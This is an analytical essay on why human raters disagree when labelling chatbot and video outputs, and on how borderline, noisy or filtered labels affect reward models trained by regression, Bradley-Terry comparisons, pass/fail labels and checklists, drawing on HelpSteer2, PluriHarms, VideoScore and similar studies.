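People disagree about ratings even when the scale has no levels. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of medium to high harm, partly because ratings near 0 or 100 have less room to vary. Nobody had to choose between neighbouring levels, so borderline cases can't explain the disagreement. The other possible causes are unclear instructions, items that hardly differ, careless or inconsistent raters, and real differences in taste or values.

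### Unclear instructions

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five-level scale throughout, but agreement rose sharply. About 1,000 annotators scored chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with at least three people scoring each response. The paper reports quadratically weighted kappa at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
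|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvements clarified whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The guidelines also include worked examples. In one, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer about a paragraph. The reply "No" earns a 4 for helpfulness, but the same answer in a full sentence earns a 3. Without the example, many raters would presumably have given both replies a 4.

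Borderline responses can't explain the first helpfulness figure, a weighted kappa of 0.465. In the cut-point model with evenly spread items, a kappa that low requires judgement noise of about 1.2 levels, which is so large that it hardly matters whether a response lies near a boundary. Even a kappa of 0.706 requires noise of about 0.7 of a level.

New instructions also raised agreement in *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for reward models that judge answers about images. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three annotators mark each answer as correct or incorrect. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then told them to look for major errors and omissions. Unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75% of cases, so the share of annotator pairs who disagreed fell from 26% to 17%.

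Borderline cases may explain part of this result. The word "major" moves the line between correct and incorrect, perhaps to a place where fewer answers lie. It may also have raised raw agreement simply by making "correct" more common, but the paper reports neither kappa nor the share of each label. However, the annotators also compared pairs of answers, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. An annotator's strictness applies equally to both answers in a pair, so the new instructions probably gave annotators a more similar idea of which faults matter. The pilot rounds may also have differed in other ways, such as which answers the annotators saw.

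### How filtering raises kappa

Besides clarifying its guidelines, the HelpSteer2 team recruited two more annotators when the first three gave a response helpfulness scores more than two points apart. It then kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so this must have happened for about a fifth of them. The vendor, Scale AI, also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. In total, the team and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

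Such filters raise agreement even when the ratings contain no information. If five people label an item good or bad by tossing coins, at least three of them always match, so keeping the three labels that agree most always gives perfect agreement. The final filter, which discards every item on which three raters differ by more than two points, has a milder effect. If the raters choose among five levels at random, it raises their weighted kappa from zero to 0.50. It would also discard 48% of the items. Wang and colleagues lost only 10%, so their ratings were clearly much better than random.

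The final filter used only helpfulness ratings. It raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which has a 0.94 correlation with helpfulness. For complexity and verbosity, which are only weakly related to helpfulness, the gain was about 0.01. In the previous stage, however, kappa rose by 0.12 for complexity and 0.19 for verbosity. If the team also used helpfulness to choose the three most concordant annotators, that choice can hardly have caused these gains. Clearer guidelines and the removal of poor annotators are more likely causes. So some of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is probably real, but the published figures don't show how much.

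Agreement on which of two responses is better also depends heavily on filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 for every part of its dataset and attributes this partly to removing outlying annotations and high-disagreement samples. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the discarded annotations to HelpSteer2, inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their two scores, and found a kappa of 0.389. Filtering explains only part of the gap, because the two figures come from different tasks and a difference between two ratings contains the noise of both.

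### Items that hardly differ

Even after all this work, kappa for coherence in HelpSteer2 was only 0.43, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. Nearly all the responses were coherent. Their average score was 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, while helpfulness had a standard deviation of 1.27. Rearranging the formula for quadratically weighted kappa shows how far apart the raters were:

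$$\text{mean squared gap}\approx 2\sigma^2(1-\kappa_w)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This gives 0.48 for coherence and 0.67 for helpfulness, so raters were closer together on the attribute with the lower kappa. If the published standard deviations describe averages of three ratings instead of single ratings, the gap comes to about 0.78 for both. Either way, raters were no further apart on coherence. Had the responses varied as much in coherence as in helpfulness, with the same gaps between raters, kappa would have been between 0.79 and 0.85.

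Borderline cases may still have lowered agreement. The average coherence rating of 3.64 suggests that many responses lay between "mostly" (3) and "perfectly" (4) coherent. But the main problem was that the responses differed too little in coherence. Adding some plainly incoherent responses would show whether raters can use the scale.

Lack of variation can't fully explain the initial kappa of 0.169, because kappa more than doubled while the team was still rating the same kind of response. At that stage, annotators also had no rule about earlier turns.

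### Careless and unstable raters

Some ratings may not reflect any settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They compared ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 comparisons were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports 20% of 683 pairs in the main text but 55% of about 44,000 pairs in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold.

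The PRISM rates would be hard to interpret even if they matched, because people were scoring the responses, and similar prompts can receive responses of different quality. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main text, only 44 were exact repeats, with the same prompt, response and model. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made up a preference on the spot in 14. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. They don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases show that extreme instability occurs but not how common it is.

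The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent in meaning, and on those, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. That is one and a half levels on a five-level scale, too large a difference to be explained by small shifts near a boundary between levels. One of the three pairs, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, is weak evidence because the average rating was 15 points lower for one wording, and raters may have seen a real difference. A pair about finding security flaws in software is more convincing. Its average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, so their shifts must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out.

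According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results support smaller effects. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority verdict, with 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

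On average, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The flips aren't necessarily due to inconsistency either. Using only a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts. They aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm range, where verdicts can easily flip when the panel changes.

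The analysis of flipped verdicts measures consistency differently from the test of similar prompts, by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. By this measure, a perfectly consistent rater would look inconsistent on a theme that mixes mild and severe prompts.

Having raters label the same item twice is a cleaner test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. On a five-level scale, they would count a change of one level as consistent, since a borderline item wouldn't normally produce a larger one. Raters who often move by two or more levels, or who change their ratings of items in the middle of a level, have some other problem. Screening raters by demographic or psychological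 traits wouldn't help much, because those traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

### Differences in taste and values

Careful, consistent raters can also disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues studied such disagreements in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, with four annotators comparing each pair. They selected pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response, and left out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. This selection excluded many near-ties, so the study can't show how common borderline disagreements are.

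Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and coded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
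| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

For example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Someone who wants a quick answer and someone who wants a list of considerations could reasonably disagree about which is better, and no change to the rating scale would resolve that disagreement.

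Many of these disagreements were large. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator scored the first response two or more levels above the second while another scored it two or more levels below. Small judgement noise would almost never cause this, but large noise could. With noise of 1.2 levels, three raters scoring two equally good, middling responses would disagree this much about one time in six. Most real pairs differ in quality, which makes noise less likely to cause disagreements this large, so it probably doesn't explain all of them.

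The coding shows that two responses differed in length, but not that length decided anyone's choice. The coders' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for each dataset. A better test would follow individual annotators. If length is a matter of taste, an annotator who chooses the shorter response in one pair should keep doing so in others. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 pairs each, which may be enough for this test.

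In Wang and colleagues' later comparison of HelpSteer2 responses, however, only 5.9% of annotators' written explanations mentioned style, as classified by a language model. The researchers had told annotators to concentrate on substance. These instructions may have worked, but people may also leave out reasons they know they aren't supposed to use. The 5.9% probably also excludes length, since verbosity was one of the dataset's own attributes.

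### When a different cut point is worth keeping

A rater with unusual cut points may just use the numbers differently from other raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-level scale. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. Yet every rater's ranking of the items correlated with the group's at 0.71 or higher. Raters who put items in much the same order can't have very different taste, so a team loses little by rescaling their scores or showing them examples of each level.

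Using a different cut point is also an error when the instructions fix the boundary between scores. A HelpSteer2 annotator who gives the full-sentence answer a 4 is not following the instructions, even if they do it consistently.

When the instructions leave the boundary to the rater, people can disagree without any of them being wrong. Li and colleagues gave their participants one harmless and one very harmful example, and asked them to place everything else according to their own values. Under those instructions, a person who consistently puts a prompt at 70 where others put it at 40 has answered correctly. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, but people of the same background can still hold different standards.

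Whether a team should keep differences between annotators depends on what the reward model is for. If a developer wants one policy on harmful requests, it should write the boundary into the instructions and treat ratings that depart from it as errors. If the model is meant to reflect what users find harmful, averaging the ratings hides the minority who object. Removing annotators who often disagree with others, as HelpSteer2's vendor did, excludes both careless annotators and consistent dissenters. Having annotators rate some items twice would distinguish the two groups, because careless annotators would contradict their own ratings more often.

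Having raters score the same items again doesn't show why consistent raters disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would give the same scores the second time. To find the cause, the team has to ask raters for their reasons or have them rate the two qualities separately.

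### Checks that separate the causes

Several causes can operate in the same dataset, so a team may need more than one of these checks.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline items | One-level disagreements, mostly near cut points | Estimate quality from other people's comparisons and see where disagreement peaks |
| Different cut points | Some raters score lower throughout, but rankings agree | Estimate each rater's severity and compare rankings |
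| Unclear instructions | Agreement rises after clarification on the same scale | Have people rate a fresh sample and calculate kappa before filtering |
| Items that hardly differ | Low kappa despite small gaps between raters | Calculate the mean squared gap and add clearly good and bad items |
| Careless or unstable raters | Raters contradict themselves, even on clear cases | Repeat some items |
| Different tastes or values | Raters agree with themselves but rank items differently | Combine repeats with comparisons and ask for reasons |

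## What borderline labels do to a trained reward model

Low agreement between raters does not always produce a poor reward model. Training fits one scoring function to thousands of labels, and random errors in those labels tend to cancel out. The harm from borderline noise therefore depends on how many labels the model averages over and whether the errors are random.

### Why noisy levels can preserve the order

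In the cut-point model, a label on a five-level scale is 1 plus the number of cut points that lie below the perceived quality. The expected label for an item of quality $q$ is therefore

$$E[L\mid q]=1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-c_k}{s}\right)$$

With any judgement noise at all, every term in the sum rises with $q$, so a better item always has a higher expected label. A regression loss pulls the model's score $r$ towards that value, because

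$$E\big[(r-L)^2\big]=\big(r-E[L]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(L)$$

When a reward model is trained with squared error, its expected loss on an item is the squared difference between its score and the expected label, plus the variance of the label. Noise increases the variance, which training can't change, but the loss is still smallest when the score equals the expected label. Given enough independently noisy labels and a flexible enough model, regression puts items in the right order even if the raters agree poorly.

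Without noise, raters with the same cut points agree perfectly, and the expected label is a step function. Clips at 2.55 and 3.45 get a 3 every time, so extra ratings can't show which is better. With noise of $s=0.2$, their expected labels differ, at 2.60 and 3.40. Audio engineers use the same effect in dithering, which adds a little noise to a signal before rounding it.

The next table compares two pairs of clips. The clips in each pair differ in real quality by 0.1, but one pair lies in the middle of level 3 (2.95 and 3.05) and the other straddles a cut point (3.45 and 3.55). The last two columns give the number of ratings each clip needs for the average ratings to rank the pair correctly 90% of the time, counting a tie as half right.

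| Judgement noise | Raw agreement, evenly spread items | Ratings needed, pair at the cut point | Ratings needed, pair in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | 100% | 1 | no number is enough |
| $s=0.2$ | 77% | about 20 | about 145 |
| $s=0.4$ | 58% | about 75 | about 85 |
| $s=0.8$ | 38% | about 240 | about 240 |

When noise rises from 0.2 to 0.4, agreement drops by 19 points, yet the middle pair becomes easier to rank. The bottom row shows that more noise isn't better in general, but a team that chooses between two sets of labels by kappa could pick the set that is less informative about quality.

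When noise is small, the order of clips is clearest from the labels for borderline clips. With $s=0.2$, the expected labels of the pair at the cut point are 0.20 apart, compared with 0.02 for the middle pair. A reward model that learned these values perfectly would rank the clips correctly but distort the spacing between them. This distortion doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order. In reinforcement learning, however, a small improvement near a boundary could earn about ten times as much reward as the same improvement in the middle of a level. With $s=0.4$, the distortion nearly disappears.

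### How the order goes wrong

Few datasets have 20 ratings per item. Suppose the clips at 3.45 and 3.55 each get one rating, from different raters with $s=0.2$. Each rating has a 60% chance of being on the same side of the cut point as its clip, which gives the first row below.

| | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 and 3.55, one rating each | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 3.45 and 3.55, average of three ratings each | 54% | 28% | 18% |
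| 2.95 and 3.05, one rating each | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Either pair, one direct comparison without ties | 64% | | 36% |

A developer might turn such ratings into pairwise labels and discard the ties. About 52% of pairs like the first would remain, and 31% of those would have the worse clip labeled as better. Averaging three ratings per clip lowers that share to 25%. In the remaining pairs, single ratings also exaggerate the difference, placing the clips a whole level apart when they differ by only a tenth of a level.

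Direct comparisons of such close clips are wrong even more often, in 36% of cases, because the rater has to choose. Lian and colleagues also criticize pairwise annotation for forcing raters to break ties between outputs of similar quality. For the pair at the cut point, 20 comparisons identify the better clip about as reliably as 20 ratings of each clip. Comparisons are most useful for pairs in the middle of a level, where nearly all single ratings tie.

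*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* shows how much extra raters help. Fifteen experts rated 150 Chinese paintings on a five-level scale and also compared them in pairs. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel of five experts. For ratings, the correlation was 0.791 with one expert and 0.910 with three. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the full panel includes the experts being tested. Comparisons gave a better ranking per expert, but they took about 108 hours in total, while ratings took 7. Three experts' ratings therefore took roughly 1.4 hours, compared with about 7 hours for one expert's comparisons.

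A regression model can learn from one rating per item if it is trained on many similar items, because it effectively averages their ratings. This averaging fails when the dataset is small, when some kind of content is rare, or when training continues until the model memorises individual labels. Most videos in the VideoScore dataset probably had only one rating, so a model trained on it depends heavily on this averaging.

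Averaging can't remove errors that are correlated with the content. Suppose the strict rater gives a 4 from 3.8 upwards, the lenient one gives it from 3.2, and their other cut points differ by the same amount. If they receive clips at random, their different standards act as extra noise. But if the strict rater scores everything from one generator and the lenient rater everything from another, a clip at 3.7 from the first generator has an expected label of 3.31, while a worse clip at 3.4 from the second has one of 3.84. More ratings from the same two people would not correct this, and the reward model could learn to treat the second generator's visual style as a sign of quality.

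The painting dataset carries this risk. Each panel of five experts rated a single category, such as landscapes or figure paintings, and individual experts' average scores differed by more than a level. If one category scores higher, its paintings may be better or its panel more lenient. The experts could consult reference paintings for each level, but only from their own category. Agreement within a panel would not expose the problem, because five equally lenient experts can agree perfectly.

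### Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs

If whole-number ratings lose useful information, a reward model trained on comparisons of the same outputs should do better than one trained on the ratings. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* tests this with five-level ratings and comparisons from the same annotators. The study used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts and arranged them into 182,000 pairs. For each pair, annotators chose a winner or a tie on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.

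The team then trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on increasing amounts of the data, with either a regression loss on the scores or a Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry version was more accurate throughout on 13,000 held-out pairs, but the test favours it because accuracy here means matching annotators' pairwise choices, the kind of label it learned from.

The size of the lead varied widely on two separate benchmarks. These are the percentages of pairs each model ranked correctly, leaving out pairs that people judged to be ties.

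| Test | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, overall | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, visual quality | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, motion quality | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment | 71.0 | 71.6 |

All three qualities were rated on the same five-level scale, so the number of levels alone can't explain why the lead was eight points for motion and less than one for text alignment. Perhaps more of the videos were similar in motion quality, or annotators judged motion differently when they saw two videos side by side. With ties included, regression was ahead by nearly two points on both visual and motion quality. The plain Bradley-Terry model often gave tied videos quite different scores.

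Independent noise should do less damage as a dataset grows, so the lasting lead in the first test suggests another cause. One possible cause is how the team settled disputes. Three annotators judged each sample, and a reviewer decided the final label when they disagreed. If the team did this for the scores too, the labels became more consistent but may have lost information. For the clips at 2.95 and 3.05 with $s=0.2$, averaging three ratings preserves the expected difference of 0.018, while taking the majority label shrinks it to about 0.001.

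Results for chatbot responses don't favour comparisons so clearly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, regression scored only 0.3 points higher than the best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, well within the sampling error of a benchmark with 2,985 tasks. But regression beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss by 84.2 to 80.3 in a category that mostly requires telling a great answer from a good one, where we would expect blurred ratings to do the most harm.

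But the Bradley-Terry model had few close pairs to learn from. The team discarded the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero and about 10% on which annotators disagreed too much, leaving 6,766 training pairs. At least three people rated each response, which would also have reduced the noise in the ratings.

The same team tried deriving preferences from the difference between two ratings and found them "comparatively lackluster" for Bradley-Terry training. Ties and reversals like those in the worked example would produce this result, although the paper gives no figures for the experiment. The result suggests that teams with only ratings may do better training on them directly.

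### Finer scores from whole-number labels

*VideoScore* compares two versions of one model trained on the same whole-number ratings from 1 to 4. One version generates a whole-number rating for each aspect of a video as text, while the other uses regression and can output a score such as 2.7. On GenAI-Bench, the regression version matched people's preferences between videos 78.5% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the text version. On VBench, the averages across five aspects were 72.1% for regression and 58.6% for text.

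If noisy labels carry information about differences within a level, a model that can output fractions should be able to use it. The regression version's higher accuracy fits this, but ties may account for much of its lead over the text version. Each video's score was the average of five aspects, so the text version's scores moved in steps of 0.2 and two videos could easily tie. Random scoring got 37.7% on GenAI-Bench, below the 50% expected from guessing, so ties probably counted as errors. If the text version tied on a quarter of the pairs and matched the regression version's accuracy on the rest, it would score 59%. Breaking those ties at random would raise its score to about 71%.

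The text version also did worse on unfamiliar videos. On EvalCrafter, a benchmark built from other videos, its text-alignment scores had a rank correlation of 0.107 with human ratings, compared with 0.595 for the regression version. On the VideoScore dataset's own test videos, both versions reached about 0.59 on text alignment. Because the gap on this aspect appeared only on new data, it probably has more to do with how the model produces its answers than with the boundaries between levels.

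The text version did slightly better on those test videos on average, with a correlation of 0.771 against 0.757, mainly because of dynamic degree. The test videos also have whole-number labels, so correctly ranking two videos that people rated at the same level doesn't raise a model's score. A team that checks its reward model only against such labels could miss the main benefit of regression.

### How often ratings and comparisons conflict

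Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often ratings and pairwise comparisons give different results. Thirteen crowdworkers rated chatbot responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item, then checked whether the ratings implied the same winner as the comparison.

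| Outcome for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings have a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In the paper, ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, but three quarters of these conflicts involved a tie in one of the two formats. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases. Random noise can cause conflicts this often when responses are close. For the two clips at 3.45 and 3.55, independent single ratings and comparisons would favor different clips in 45% of untied cases.

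Noise probably explains only part of the disagreement between comparisons and ratings. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated the responses marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The two groups seem to have applied different criteria, and a finer rating scale would not change that.

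Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a smaller model, Alpaca-7B, and had people judge the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time with no reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses separately, the gains over using no reward model were 5 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparisons model.

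So the large advantage of training on comparisons appeared only when the test also used comparisons. The same could be true of the video results. The model trained on comparisons also had nearly twice as many labels (46,500 versus 24,600), so its lead is harder to attribute to the format.

### Experiments with AI-generated labels

An AI model can both rate and compare a large number of outputs, which makes it easier to retrain with a different kind of label. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports an experiment in which the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B learned from its own judgements of paintings. Before training, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.504 with the expert scores. The correlation rose to 0.557 after training on its own ratings, 0.628 after training on majority votes from its comparisons, and 0.709 after training on scores calculated from its comparisons.

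The expert scores came largely from comparisons, but the three training methods ranked in the same order when the researchers tested them against the experts' average ratings, so the test format can't explain the whole advantage. Borderline noise may not explain all of it either, because the model's original ratings were also poorly calibrated, which could happen without noise near the cut points.

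*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what contradictory labels do. GPT-5-mini used a 1-to-5 scale to score videos of robots for progress on a task and to score answers to questions about the videos. It also compared videos and answers in pairs. In 20.15% of pairs, the scores put the items in the opposite order to the comparison.

The team corrected the scores by changing them as little as possible until none contradicted a comparison. In the paper's example, the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average of 2.5 and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. If the comparisons are right, the correction before rounding can only bring the scores closer to the true ones, but any errors in the comparisons carry over into the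 scores.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,030 human-labelled test samples. Overall accuracy combines how close the model's scores were to the human scores with how often it got comparisons right. Self-consistency measures how often the model's own scores and comparisons agreed.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.09 | 64.81 |
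| Without the scores that needed correction | 76.59 | 67.08 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the corrected scores | 77.96 | 71.90 |

Correcting the labels improved self-consistency by seven points but overall accuracy by less than one. Accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point for a model twice the size. Even these small gains may not come entirely from better labels, because the models trained on the original labels had no reinforcement learning stage. We would expect a small effect if training already averages out most of the contradictions. The method also changed fewer than 7% of the scores, which limited the possible improvement.

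Comparisons by AI models can be unreliable too. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the order of the two outputs was reversed. The paper's reward model for visual generation learns partly from comparisons but scores each output separately when used to train another model.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of borderline noise. The contradictory scores for robot videos could come from near-ties or from GPT-5-mini misunderstanding a video, and the human studies change the whole labelling format. No published study appears to have varied borderline noise alone and measured its effect on a reward model.

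Such a study could start with items whose quality many people have already measured. One training set would give every item its correct level. A second would randomly move items near a cut point to the neighbouring level, with the probabilities that the cut-point model predicts. A third would contain the same number of one-level errors, spread over all items. Researchers could train the same reward model on each set and test it on new comparisons, including pairs from the same level. If the errors average out as the cut-point model predicts, any harm from the second set should shrink as the number of training items grows, and with enough items, a reward model trained on that set should rank pairs near the cut points better than one trained on the set with no errors.

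## Label formats and training losses for borderline cases

If errors near the cut points mostly average out in training, a remedy is worth using only if it takes little effort or also solves another problem. Some researchers change the answer options by removing levels or adding a way for raters to record doubt. Others keep the options and change how the reward model learns from the ratings.

### Pass or fail

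The crudest remedy is to keep only one cut point on the scale. Lian and colleagues ask annotators only whether a video passes or fails on one quality, such as whether bodies and objects keep a plausible shape. To test the format, they had five annotators label a sample this way and also judge videos in pairs. The chance agreement in the last row follows from the raw agreement and kappa.

| | Pass or fail | Pairwise comparison |
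|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Implied chance agreement | 55% | 30% |

With three options, chance agreement can't fall below a third, so annotators must have had at least four options when they compared videos, perhaps degrees of preference or two kinds of tie. The difference in the number of options makes raw agreement hard to compare. Agreement is 23 points higher for pass/fail labels, but random labelling would have produced a gap of 25 points. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also tends to fall as the number of options grows, so a kappa of 0.35 on four or more options is not clearly worse than 0.49 on two.

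The test was also small. Krippendorff's alpha differs from kappa here only by a correction for sample size (0.4939 against 0.4925 for single videos, 0.3516 against 0.3494 for pairs), and the size of that correction implies about 75 videos and 60 pairs. Each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the gap between them could be partly due to chance. The test also didn't include a five-level scale, so it can't show that two levels work better than five.

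With pass/fail labels, two annotators still disagreed about a video 23% of the time, because one cut point remains. If the videos were spread evenly over a 1-to-5 scale, judgement noise of about 0.8 of a level would produce that much disagreement. Raters with the same noise would agree only 38% of the time when using all five levels. Switching to pass/fail can therefore double raw agreement without reducing the noise in annotators' judgements.

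### Training on pass/fail labels

Lian and colleagues turn the labels into pairs by treating every passing video as better than every failing one, even when the two come from different prompts. They train on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Pairing across prompts lets them use prompts that have only one video. Reward models trained on such pairs scored within a point of models trained on same-prompt pairs in all four accuracy tests.

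Random pairing also dilutes borderline errors. Suppose quality ranges evenly over four units, the cut point lies in the middle, and each video has one label. The share of pass–fail pairs in which the failing video is really the better one is then

$$\frac{s^2}{8}$$

With $s=0.8$ this is 8%, although raters disagree about single videos 23% of the time. A pair is likely to come out in the wrong order only if both videos lie near the cut point, which isn't the case for most random pairs.

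Pass/fail labels lose detail about videos far from the cut point. On pairs of one passed and one failed video, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when a video's score equals the log-odds that a rater would pass it, plus a constant. If $s=0.2$, a video half a unit above the cut point fails about once in 160 ratings, and a much better one almost never fails. Few datasets have enough ratings to distinguish the two. On a five-level scale, raters might have given them a 4 and a 5.

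Lian and colleagues go further and make the scores of passing videos more alike. They add pairs of two passing videos, which they treat as ties, with the loss

$$L=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The loss for a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, since a reward model that gives a few passing videos unusually high scores can lead the generator to copy their quirks. Adding 150,000 such ties to 350,000 pass–fail pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%. But a video generator trained with that reward model scored 0.900 on a benchmark of how realistic people look, compared with 0.869 when the reward model was trained without ties.

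Lian and colleagues left out ties between two failing videos, because one may be far worse than the other. A separate run that included these ties scored 0.870 on the benchmark. The same objection applies to ties between passing videos if a borderline pass is paired with a flawless one. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend ties between passing videos only for qualities where two such videos differ negligibly or not at all.

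### Checklists

As further support for yes-or-no labels, Lian and colleagues cite the annotator agreement in *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which reports 89.29% for its 61 yes-or-no questions about each image and 89.33% for its 64 about each video. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Agreement of 89.3% corresponds to a kappa of 0.79 if the answers to a question split evenly, but only 0.41 if 90% of the answers are the same. The answers were uneven enough that Xu and colleagues had to rebalance them before training.

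The percentages also look high because of how the team made the questions. It defined graded options for each of 20 aspects of a video, then split the options into a series of yes-or-no questions. A five-level scale might become four questions, from "Is it at least a 2?" to "Is it at least a 5?" Two raters who always chose neighbouring levels would give the same answer to three of the four, so their consistency would be 75% even though they never chose the same level.

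The video checklist has about three questions per aspect. If they all work like steps on a scale, the checklist still has all the scale's cut points, with one question for each. In that case, 89% consistency means that raters were about a third of a level apart on average. Assuming they never differed by more than one level, they would have chosen the same level only about two thirds of the time.

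Xu and colleagues themselves credit the consistency to training, quality checks and a guide with more than ten examples for each judgement. Those measures could help on any scale. The checklist does have an advantage in training, because the final score is a weighted sum of the answers:

$$R=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The team learned the weights $w_i$ from people's choices between pairs. One borderline answer changes the score by one weight, and the other answers still separate items that share it. The cost is the labelling, which came to about five million answers for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos.

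### Recording a tie

Pairwise labels have borderline cases of their own, since a rater who sees no difference may have to pick a winner anyway. A tie option avoids this, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no place for ties. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* uses a version that does:

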